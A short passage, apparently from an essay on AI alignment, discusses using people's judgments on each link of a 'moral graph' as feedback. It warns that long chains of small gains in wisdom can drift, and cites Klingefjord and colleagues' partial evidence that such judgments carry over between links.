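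In the moral graph, people's judgments about each new link would serve as the outside feedback. A long chain of small gains in wisdom could go wrong as Clara's small steps did, so people should also compare the last value in a chain directly with the first. Klingefjord and colleagues found some evidence that judgments of wisdom carry over from one link to the next, but they did not test long chains.
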